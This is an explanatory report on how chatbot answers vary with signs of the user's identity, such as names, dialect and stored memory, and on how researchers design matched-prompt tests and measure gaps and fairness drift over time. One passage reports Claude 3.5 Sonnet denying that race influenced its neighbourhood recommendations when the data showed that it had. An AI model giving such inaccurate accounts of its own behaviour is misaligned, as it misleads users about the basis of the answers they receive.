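# How chatbots' answers and tone vary with signs of who the user is, and how that variation is tested and tracked over time

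## What does it mean for a chatbot to treat users differently?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage piece by piece. A model used by millions of people may answer the same request differently if the text it receives also includes a name, a dialect or a line about the user's background. Its answers may then vary with the user's gender, race, age, education or origin. Researchers test for this by sending a model the same request many times and changing only the sign of who is asking.

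One such request asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes chose one reading and sometimes the other. When Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, sent the request under different user names, the mix of readings shifted with the name. The same words may therefore get a woman ideas for a classroom and a man ideas for an engineering lab. When the request said "some" instead of "5", both names got the same mix.

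Two differing answers prove little on their own, because a chatbot often words its answer differently each time. The model builds an answer piece by piece, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early pick can change the rest of the answer. Eloundou and colleagues point out that if names had no influence and everyone had an even chance of either reading of "ECE", a quarter of all woman–man pairs would still show education for her and engineering for him, and another quarter would show the reverse. To find out whether the name matters, a tester has to compare many answers for each name.

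### Fairness to the user and fairness to others

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Third-person fairness concerns people whom a system ranks or screens, for example for a loan, a job or a prison sentence. When someone asks a chatbot to polish her résumé, the quality of the help she gets is a matter of first-person fairness. If an employer then runs that résumé through a model to decide whom to interview, third-person fairness applies to her as well.

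Most research on algorithmic fairness has dealt with screening, and its tools are hard to apply to conversations with a chatbot. Statistical parity, for instance, requires a system to approve the same share of each group, but a chatbot asked for a bedtime story isn't approving or rejecting anyone. The two kinds of fairness can also overlap. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, the answer affects them both.

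### How identity reaches the model

In a text chat, the model has only text to go on, but the user may not have typed all of it in that conversation. The company usually places a system prompt, a block of instructions and background information, before the user's first message. This prompt can include stored facts about the user.

A name is the simplest sign of who a user is. Inflection's chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name. ChatGPT's Memory feature keeps facts from one chat for use in later ones, and it can store a name that the user states outright or reveals unintentionally. In 2024 the user's name was the most common memory, and ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats. Users can also write a profile of themselves in a separate feature, custom instructions, which may directly or indirectly reveal their religion, age, sexual orientation or disability. Names also appear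 in the conversation itself, such as at the top of a résumé the user wants revised or in a much earlier message in a long chat.

Users also tell chatbots who they are, and chatbots can bring up those details even when they have little bearing on the task. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examined answers to programming problems from users with stated backgrounds. The model referred to the user in a greeting in 65.6% of cases and to the user's experience in 53.0%, counting both its written reasoning and its final answer. It made fewer such references when the problems were harder.

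Users also give signals without stating anything about themselves. Dialect, spelling and the typical errors of a second-language writer appear in nearly every sentence a person types, and the topic alone may hint at who is asking. *DAIQ* (2025) had models infer the asker's gender from a question alone, then compared the answer to the plain question with answers written for a man and for a woman. In all three models in that comparison, the plain answer was closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had inferred. This does not show that anyone got a worse answer, but it suggests that leaving out the name does not make a request neutral.

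A demographic proxy is a feature of the input, such as a name or dialect, that correlates with membership of a group without stating it. Proxies can mislead in individual cases, since many people have names that a stranger would assign to the wrong group. A cue is the signal a test gives the model, which may be a name, a dialect, a conversation history or an explicit statement.

How a model responds to a cue depends a good deal on its training. Developers first train the model to predict text, and it picks up many of the associations in that text. In post-training, they adjust it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. Eloundou and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, was asked "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, its answer to a user called Melissa wrongly described this as a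 ratio of adults to infants, and its answer to a user called Anthony wrongly described it as a ratio of chromosomes to crossovers in genetic algorithms. The finished model answered both users that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

### Quality, tone, gap and drift

Quality means how correct, complete, usable and forthcoming an answer is, including whether the model answers at all. An engineering student who gets a list of nursery activities has received a low-quality answer, however well written it is. Tone means how warm, polite, confident, formal, simple or condescending the answer is. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) gives an example of a difference in tone, which the company marks as untypical. When users wrote "hi", the chatbot replied "Hey Jack! How's it going?" to one and "Hi Jill! How is your day going?" to another. Both got the same amount of help, but Jill's greeting is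 slightly more formal. Quality and tone can also change together, as when a simpler explanation leaves out a step that the user needed.

Calling a difference "personalization" or "bias" does not settle whether it is a fault. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes two research traditions that study the same behaviour. One looks at how models adapt to a user's attributes, and the other audits their output for disparities between groups.

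To compare groups, researchers score many answers on one measure and take averages. The gap is the difference between two groups' averages:

gap = average score for group A − average score for group B

Fairness drift is a change in that gap over time:

fairness drift = gap at the later date − gap at the earlier date

Suppose that in March a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly for group A and 76% for group B, a gap of 4 points. If the figures rise to 88% and 84% by September, the chatbot has improved but the gap is unchanged, so there has been no fairness drift. If they rise to 88% and 80% instead, the gap has doubled to 8 points, which is fairness drift even though both groups get better answers than before.

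The term "fairness drift" comes from work on medical software. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defined it as "differential performance drift across subpopulations", meaning that performance changes more for some groups than for others. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, then looked for it in models that predict complications after surgery, using data from 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They recomputed the performance gaps by race and sex for each quarter over ten years, and found drift both in models they left unchanged and in models they updated.

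So a gap can change even when the model does not. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of property valuation, describes one way this happens. Assessed values stay fixed between reassessments, while prices rise faster in some parts of the market than in others. With chatbots, the model often does change, either because it is updated under the same name (version drift) or because the name starts to refer to a different model (product drift).

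In this report, "drift" always means change over time. Some authors use the word for a difference between users at a single moment. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), for example, uses "symbolic drift" for the shift in a model's reasoning when someone adds stored facts about the user to a question. This report calls that an effect of a cue.

### The résumé experiment

The method of changing only a name is much older than chatbots. Around 1970, British researchers were sending employers matched applications from fictitious candidates. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. The researchers randomly gave one résumé in each pair a white-sounding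 name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other an African American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones.

The researchers searched Massachusetts birth records from the 1970s for first names far more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not think of them as African American names, even though the records showed they were distinctively so.

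Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African American-sounding names. The difference is 3.20 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. By the experiment's estimates, a white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as about eight extra years of work experience. A better résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for white-sounding names and by 0.51 points for African American-sounding names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

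About 8.4% of employers favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the African American-sounding ones. The rest, most of whom called nobody, treated the two alike. The evidence for discrimination is the gap between 8.4% and 3.5%, just as the evidence in the "ECE" case would be a gap between the number of stereotyped pairs and the number of reversed ones.

Random assignment makes the result convincing. Earlier studies had sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but no two actors differ only in race, and these actors knew the purpose of the study. The same résumé, by contrast, could go out under either kind of name. Bertrand and Mullainathan also acknowledged the design's limits. It measured callbacks rather than job offers. Some employers may have overlooked the name or not connected it with race, and people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group. A name may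 also suggest social class, but when they compared callbacks with the education of mothers who had chosen each name, they found little relationship.

The employers in that experiment were judging other people, so its findings concern third-person fairness. First-person research borrows the design. In a matched-prompt test, a chatbot replaces the employer and a user's request replaces the résumé. The researcher sends the request many times, changing only the cue, and compares the answers. Researchers can send a model the identical request a thousand times, which they could not do with an employer. But the answers are harder to score than callbacks because they are paragraphs of text, and a large test produces more of them than people can read. Many researchers therefore use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. In OpenAI's study of user names, the model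 judge agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones.

### Why small differences can matter

Gaps between users may be far smaller than the one in the résumé experiment, but chatbots give an enormous number of answers. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The number of actual people is probably somewhat lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, a problem that Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) describes.

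In 2024 OpenAI put the rate of harmful stereotypes linked to users' names at around 0.1%. If 1.2 billion users each had one chat a week, and a name were available in 15% of chats, as in 2024, that rate would mean 180,000 chats a week with a stereotyped difference. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the rates are two years old and come from earlier models, and most people surely chat more than once a week.

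Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they measured. Many are probably as harmless as the two greetings for Jack and Jill. Others could add up for one person, because a name stored in Memory carries over between chats and can influence advice on schoolwork, health and job applications over several years. Users are unlikely to notice, because they see only the answers they receive.

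## When is a different answer unfair?

A gap in a matched-prompt test shows that the cue changed the answers. Whether that is a fault depends on the tester's standard. The strictest standard, identical treatment, requires that two users who send the same request get the same answer, apart from random variation in wording. A looser standard, equal quality, allows wording, examples and tone to differ as long as both answers are equally correct, complete and usable. A third standard, adaptation, counts an answer as good when it fits the person who asked, so people with different needs should get different answers.

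People disagree about whether software should adapt to the user or treat everyone the same. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, varied names, parental roles, countries, dialect and informal spelling in short messages, then asked crowd workers how software that suggests replies should respond. Those who favoured adaptation cited social norms, cultural differences and the courtesy of matching another person's way of speaking. Those who favoured identical treatment, which the study calls invariance, feared false assumptions, thought adaptation unnecessary or too hard for software to do well, or believed in one correct way of using language. The study also found that a casual spelling such as "freeeezing" could leave a writer with no suggested reply at all, which fails every standard.

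### Counterfactual fairness

Identical treatment has a well-known formal relative. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, such as race, and a is the person's actual group. X stands for the other known facts about the person, U for unobserved background factors, and Ŷ for the system's prediction. A←a′ means "with A set to a′". Given everything known about the person, each possible prediction y must be as likely as it would be if the person belonged to group a′.

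Checking this requires a causal model, a set of equations describing which features influence which others. The analyst estimates the person's background factors from the known facts, switches the attribute to its other value, and recalculates everything the attribute influences, including the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car insurer. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while people of one race prefer red cars for unrelated reasons and drive as safely as anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race, even if it never looks at race. Its pricing is unfair under the definition because changing a driver's race would change the likely colour of the car, and therefore the premium. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can remove the unfairness by including race in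 the calculation.

A matched-prompt test is narrower than a full counterfactual comparison because it holds the request fixed. Changing a person's race in the counterfactual would also change everything that race affects, and someone who had grown up in another group might have written a different request. A chatbot could therefore pass the test and still serve one group worse, for instance by handling badly the questions that group tends to ask.

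### Can anyone change race or sex alone?

Some philosophers object that the counterfactual itself makes little sense. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women applied more often to the most competitive departments, and the gap vanished within departments. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department, which also affects admission. To separate the two routes, an analyst must assume modularity, which means that either route could be changed without affecting the other.

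Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this gets the nature of sex wrong. Many of the things treated as effects of sex are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in a given society. An analyst who strips them away is left with a bodily feature, without the social meaning that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, give an example for race. If an analyst tries to change a man's race from Black to white while keeping his name, Jamal, and his degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, the name and the degree no longer carry the same social meaning. The analyst also has to decide which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one closer to ours than another, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out.

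Testing cues avoids much of this difficulty. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) points out that the résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan changed a name that employers take as a sign of race, not anyone's race itself. He compares this to the art market, where a researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to see what authenticity adds to the price, but can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

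A matched-prompt test therefore only has to establish that the answers shifted when the tester changed the cue and kept the rest of the text the same. That can be true regardless of what race is, but it supports a weaker conclusion. As Lucy and colleagues note, such studies show how a system responds to features of language, which may differ from how it responds to social groups.

Calling a shift in a chatbot's answers racial discrimination also requires deciding whether assumptions about class count as part of race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which typically Black names also triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher who holds perceived class constant may be removing part of what people perceive when they perceive race, while one who lets it vary is counting class assumptions as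 racial ones. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't reject tests of discrimination, but they argue that this choice rests on a view of just treatment, which researchers ought to state and defend.

Suppose a chatbot recommends cheaper colleges to Lakisha than to Emily because its training text links the name Lakisha with lower incomes. Analysts might disagree about whether this is an effect of race or class. But Lakisha never mentioned money, and a tester who thinks a first name is no reason to assume a small budget can call the answer unfair either way.

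Mossé and colleagues take a middle position. They treat race as a higher-level feature made up of lower-level ones, just as red includes crimson and scarlet. If a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Changing a name can likewise count as changing race, as long as the researcher states which lower-level features belong to race, so that critics can dispute that definition.

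### Personalisation and stereotyping

Adapting answers to the user looks most attractive where the standard answer already suits one group better than others. For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven models of that period about 120,000 requests for recommendations of US universities and city neighbourhoods. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others mentioned things associated with a racial group, used its dialect, or stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). The researchers then looked up the user's group's share of the population at each recommended university or neighbourhood.

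White users received similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, and these resembled the answers to requests with no identity cues. For Black, Hispanic and Asian users, the share of their own group in the recommendations rose sharply when they stated their race, and rose less when they only mentioned things associated with it. Dialect alone had little effect. Leaving identity out would therefore remove the stereotypes but keep a default that fits White users best. However, this measure shows how closely recommendations resemble the user's group, not whether they satisfy the user, and a Black student may not want to attend a mostly Black university.

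Other results from the same experiment are reasons not to guess. When users stated their race, the models tended to describe science and engineering programmes to Asian students and agricultural ones to Black students. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users were a very narrow selection, containing only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. Details associated with one race, such as playing basketball, can mislead because they are true of people of every race. US institutions also have a long history of steering minorities into housing in particular districts.

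A chatbot may learn little about an individual from a group label. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that giving models a demographic profile made their answers stereotyped rather than personal. With a profile, GPT-5.1 scored 80.8% on the paper's measure of homogenisation, although it was among the better models without one. Real conversation history partly offset the stereotyping, and helped most where it was worst. This is a reason to adapt to what a user has said rather than to a demographic category.

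Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) propose in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* that a model should adapt to a user's demographic group only when the user asks it to. They tested eight models that take spoken input, where a voice can reveal age and gender. Most of the models often recognised these traits but made little use of them when a user asked for a tailored answer. Yet the models showed stereotyped behaviour towards female and elderly speakers without being asked to tailor their answers. Stating the speaker's group in text improved the requested adaptation but also strengthened the stereotypes.

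Not all researchers accept such a rule. Ambilduke and colleagues point out that another benchmark, ParaS2S, rewards gender-tailored answers that no one requested, so the same behaviour can raise a chatbot's score on one test and lower it on another. Taken literally, the rule also seems too strict. A user who mentions that she is pregnant while asking about a medicine hasn't explicitly requested a tailored answer, but she would surely want one.

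Users could judge for themselves whether a different answer was unfair if they knew when their identity had influenced it. Kantharuban and colleagues therefore followed chatbots' recommendations with the question "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The replies were unreliable. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied that race had influenced its neighbourhood recommendations to Black users, the recommended neighbourhoods were on average 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no cue to the user's identity. The researchers call for chatbots to reveal such influence and let users control it.

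Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes in advance for a system with so many uses. They say companies that build products on a model should instead disclose how they personalise answers and test the results in the setting where people use them. They concede that disclosure does not guarantee accountability.

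### When ignoring a difference is the error

A model can also err by treating groups alike. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing shop that forbids employees to cover their heads. US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the shop may refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab. An answer that treats both the same way is bad legal information. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded ignoring group differences.

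Their own benchmark separates questions of fact, which they call descriptive, from normative questions, whose answers depend on stated values. They leave out a further type, correlation tasks, because such a task doesn't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Each of their eight sets has 1,000 questions that call for distinguishing between groups and 1,000 that call for equal treatment. They compute two scores:

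DiffAware = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where equal treatment was right)

If a model draws the right distinction on 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly draws one on 200 of the others, its DiffAware score is 0.60 and its CtxtAware score is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing scores one third on both.

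GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, two models from 2024, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely passed 0.75 on these newer ones. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias generally lowered DiffAware. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was after being told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led the models to also make them where they shouldn't.

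These scores come from multiple-choice questions, mostly about other people, so they don't measure how a chatbot treats its users. But they do show why a tester can't count every difference as a fault.

### Training a model to tell the cases apart

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorted requests by whether group membership should matter, then trained a model on the result. The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, gave each pair one of three labels, following a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

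| Label | What a good model does | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Gives both versions the same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Uses the demographic information | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | May tailor the answer or not | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

The person described is sometimes not the user, as in the filmmaker example, so the data mix first-person and third-person fairness. The researchers acknowledge that the labels rest on judgements others could dispute.

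For invariant pairs they relax the demand for identical text. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, Y an answer, and H(Y) its substance: the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Invariance then requires, for every possible substance h:

P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′)

Names and pronouns may change, but the advice may not.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't enforce this. In the common method that Demir and colleagues used, the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a reward model (a separate program trained on human preferences) scores them, and training favours the better ones. The method never compares answers across the two versions of a prompt. The reward model also scored the same answer higher under the white version in 69.0% of comparisons, and higher under the male version in 73.8%. It scored answers slightly higher under the version they were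 written for, which trains the answering model to tailor its answers to each version.

Their most successful remedy compares the two sets of answers under one prompt. It takes the answers written for the man, swaps words such as "he" and "she", and scores them under the woman's prompt beside the answers written for her. It then does the reverse. Training penalises the squared differences between the average scores:

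½(mean r(x, y) − mean r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½(mean r(x′, y′) − mean r(x′, τ(y)))²

Here y and y′ are answers to x and x′, r is the reward score, and τ is the word swap. Because each bracket uses a single prompt, a general preference for the male version cancels out.

The researchers used three models to judge open-ended answers. They gave each model one answer, told it to consider the same prompt with the group swapped, and had it score the answer from 0 to 4 on substance, assumed capability, tone and the absence of unsolicited remarks about identity. They then took the median of the three judges' average scores. Chance-corrected agreement between judges was only fair, at 0.26 for invariant pairs on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because no judge saw both answers, the judges could easily miss a plausible but lower figure given to one group.

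Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but lowered all four marks. The new method kept the marks highest while retaining most of the gain in helpfulness. It slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it, and the gap on a yes-or-no decision test still ended larger than it started. When training also included dependent pairs, the model kept using demographic information where it was relevant. However, on multiple-choice questions that call for a distinction, it gave fewer correct answers than the ordinarily trained model.

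A less successful method made the model's word-by-word probabilities similar under both prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse in open answers. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, a model trained this way suggested collecting an employer's matching pension contributions and paying off high-interest debt only to "a white person", and suggested turning to churches and Black-led nonprofits only to "a black person".

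Demir and colleagues found that reinforcement learning amplifies bias, while in OpenAI's "44:4" example the same kind of training removed a stereotype. The two cases had different starting points. Demir and colleagues began with a small model they had first tuned on 10,000 prompts containing no reference to people, which left it unusually even-handed and not very helpful. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can widen differences, but does not show that it always does.

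### A salary, a screening and a story

Suppose Emily and Greg each ask what starting salary to request, and give the same job, city and experience. Under both identical treatment and equal quality, they should get the same figure on average. Adaptation doesn't justify a different figure, because a first name isn't evidence of skill or the local cost of living. Emily asked what to request, so giving her a lower figure because women in the job earn less could carry that gap into her own pay. If she had instead asked "What do women in this job earn?", the question would be descriptive and the answer should depend on sex. If Emily and Greg get the same figure but only Greg gets warm encouragement, they haven't been treated identically, though the answers might still be equal in quality.

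Suppose a 55-year-old asks which cancer screenings to have. Someone with a cervix and someone with a prostate may need different tests. If users have stated the relevant facts, giving them the same answer could serve them worse, and the pair belongs under "dependent". Both answers should still be equally thorough. If the only cue is a name, a chatbot that adapts its answer is guessing, and it might not tell a transgender man called Greg about cervical screening. A safer answer covers both cases or asks which applies, whatever the name.

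A request for a short story has no correct answer. Wang and colleagues place creative storytelling among correlation tasks and suggest offering the user several options. It would probably count as agnostic under Demir and colleagues' labels. The equal-quality standard allows different plots if the stories are equally inventive and well written, and a user who asks for a heroine like herself should get one. But if Emily's stories are mostly about weddings and Greg's are mostly about space travel, the pattern follows a stereotype, even though each story may be fine on its own. The identical-treatment standard would rule out that pattern and the equal-quality standard might not, so the tester has to say before the test which standard applies.

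## How is a matched-prompt test built and run?

After choosing a standard of fairness, a tester picks the requests and cues, collects and scores the answers, and calculates the gap. A careless choice at any step can produce a false gap or hide a real one.

*Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) describes a 2006 test of this kind on librarians, in which Shachaf and Horowitz sent questions to online library services under different names. Questions signed with African American or Arab-sounding names got less complete and less courteous replies. The experiment tested first-person fairness, because the librarians were serving the person who wrote to them. Wang, Clark and Peña ran a similar test with language models in the librarian's role.

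### Choosing the requests

A tester can write the requests or take them from real conversations. Wang, Clark and Peña wrote six email templates, including one from a job applicant who doesn't know how to upload a résumé and one from someone who has forgotten an email password. Anyone can reuse such templates, but six cover very little of what people ask. Real conversations cover far more, but they are private, and few organisations outside the AI companies have many of them.

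Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, started from a published classification of what people use ChatGPT for and wrote requests in Spanish for advice in nine areas of life. They picked tasks where they expected bias, which makes a difference easier to find but means the results don't describe average use.

Wherever the requests come from, they must match word for word across conditions. If one version also mentions a deadline or sounds more worried, the tester can't tell whether the name or the other difference changed the answer. Dialect is an exception because the wording is itself the cue, so the tester can only make sure that both versions ask for the same thing.

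### Choosing the cue and the baseline

The tester next chooses the cue and where to put it. In the library study, the name came at the bottom of an email. Abeliuk and colleagues opened each request with "Mi nombre es", Spanish for "My name is", followed by a Chilean name. OpenAI's researchers put the name among the facts that ChatGPT stores about a user. Findings about names may not hold for other cues.

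A test needs more than one name per group, because every name has associations of its own. Wang, Clark and Peña sampled first names from US Social Security records, separately for men and women, and surnames from the 2010 census, which gives the racial make-up of the people with each surname. Common names came up more often, as they do in life. The names were realistic but a weak cue to race, because only the surname carried information about it and many Black and White Americans share surnames. The three models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B, showed no compelling differences by race, but they may not have been able to tell the groups apart.

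A good test also sends each request with no cue. Suppose the answers score 80 on average with men's names and 74 with women's names. If the answers without a name average 80, the women's names have lowered the quality, but if they average 74, the men's names have raised it. A developer would look for a different cause in each case.

A no-cue baseline can't rule out that the model would react to any edit, regardless of its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 multiple-choice questions about patients. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when the researchers swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence. The difference is about seven questions, too few to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias. The questions described patients rather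 than the user, but the same problem arises with cues about the user.

Yang and colleagues therefore measure two changes for each request and subtract one from the other:

excess effect = change in the answer when the cue changes − change in the answer when only the wording changes

The rewording should change about as many words as swapping the cue does, since a larger edit is likely to change the answer more. A tester can also add an irrelevant sentence to the request, or send the same request again to see how much the answers vary.

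Comparing only how much the answers change can miss a bias, however. Rewording a prompt might flip 14% of answers in no particular direction, and a woman's name might flip the same share, but always for the worse. Yang and colleagues therefore also test the direction of the change when they have a prediction about it. With this test, they found a clear gender bias in models that guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

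### Collecting and scoring the answers

Because a chatbot words its answers differently each time, the tester needs many answers for each cue. Wang, Clark and Peña ran batches of 500 emails, with 41 or 42 for each of twelve combinations of sex and race, and repeated the batches with different random starting points. Abeliuk and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks words, to zero and relied on 138 different name and surname combinations for variety. This removes most of the random variation that people get in everyday use, so the test is less realistic. The tester needs more answers to detect a smaller gap.

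Abeliuk and colleagues recommend choosing what to score before seeing any results, because a tester who tries enough measures will find a difference on one by chance. They suggest scoring the richness of the language, how positive or hesitant the answer sounds, whether it covers the necessary information, whether its facts stay the same, and any figures it recommends, such as a salary.

When a model judge does the scoring, the tester should hide the cue from it. If an answer begins "Dear Lakisha", the name may affect the judge's score. Abeliuk and colleagues removed such details, had one judge rate how technical each answer was and another how helpful, then compared a sample of 198 ratings with those of human readers. Agreement was only moderate, with correlations of 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the five human readers were also co-authors.

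How the model is asked to judge also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who gave models applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Switching between rating applications one at a time and ranking them against each other made about as much difference as changing the names. Anyone who uses a model to compare chatbot answers rather than applications must also choose between rating and ranking.

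A test can also work without a judge. Wang, Clark and Peña trained simple programs to predict the patron's sex or race from the words in the librarian model's reply. If the predictions are no better than chance, the programs have found no pattern in the replies' wording. The programs found a pattern for sex in only one model and setting, and it came from the salutation. This method doesn't require deciding what a good answer is, so it also can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one in similar words.

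### Calculating the gap

The tester now has a score for every answer. The safest way to combine the scores is to compare the groups within each request first and average afterwards. For request i:

d(i) = average score of group A's answers to request i − average score of group B's answers to request i

Over n requests:

gap = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)] ÷ n

Averaging all the answers together gives the same result if both groups have the same number of answers to every request. If they don't, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose every answer to an easy request scores 90 and every answer to a hard one scores 50, whoever asks. Because of random assignment or lost data, group A has eight answers to the easy request and two to the hard one, while group B has two and eight. The overall averages are 82 and 58, which suggests a gap of 24 points even though the groups score the same on each request.

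Looking only at the overall average can hide a gap in one kind of request. In the Chilean test by Abeliuk and colleagues, most differences across all nine areas were small and not statistically significant. The main exception was employment, where GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users whose names suggested high social status, by 0.48 standard deviations, and the judge rated its advice to them as more helpful. Qwen-2.5, a Chinese open model, was more positive towards users with low-status names, by 0.37 standard deviations. The newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in how positive, hesitant or assertive it was. Because the researchers did not correct for testing so many combinations of areas, models and measures, the employment result justifies a larger test on job advice but is not yet a firm finding.

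### OpenAI's test of user names

The largest published test of this kind, a study of user names by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, drew on millions of real ChatGPT requests. It covered six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the newer o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI has since replaced all of them in ChatGPT, so the results describe the chatbot as it was in 2024.

The researchers took the first message of a stored chat and had the model answer it again as if a different name were stored for the user. They used first names typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. When they compared races, they kept gender the same, for example by comparing Black women's names with White women's names. The biases they measured with names in Memory correlated highly with those measured with names in custom instructions.

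They replayed only the first message because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message. The test therefore can't detect differences that build up over a conversation. It also leaves out surnames. Because it holds the request fixed, it misses any effect of a group's typical writing style or choice of topics.

The study used GPT-4o as the judge mainly because real chats can contain medical histories, legal troubles and other things people wouldn't want a researcher to read. OpenAI removed identifying details from the private chats before GPT-4o processed them, and the researchers received only totals and short descriptions. They developed and checked their method on two public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat, and human raters saw only public requests.

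GPT-4o also helped to sort the requests by subject. It proposed areas of use from a sample of 10,000 requests, and the researchers settled on nine: art, business and marketing, education, employment, entertainment, health, law, technology and travel. Within these they defined 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or solving a maths problem. GPT-4o then sorted about a million more requests, and roughly two-thirds did not fit any task. The results for particular tasks therefore cover about a third of the requests, but the researchers also calculated overall rates for English requests of every kind.

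### Answer quality

Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random chats on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and politeness. They found no statistically significant differences by gender or race.

That is reassuring, especially given the size of the sample. But real requests seldom come with an answer key, so "accuracy" here means that another model from the same company rated the answer as accurate. If GPT-4o mini made an error that GPT-4o would also make, GPT-4o would probably not mark it down. An average over 100,000 mixed chats could also hide a gap in one task, as the Chilean results suggest.

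### Harmful stereotypes, minus chance

The second measure compares two answers to the same request, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, or for names from two racial groups. GPT-4o received both answers without the names. It classified whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither.

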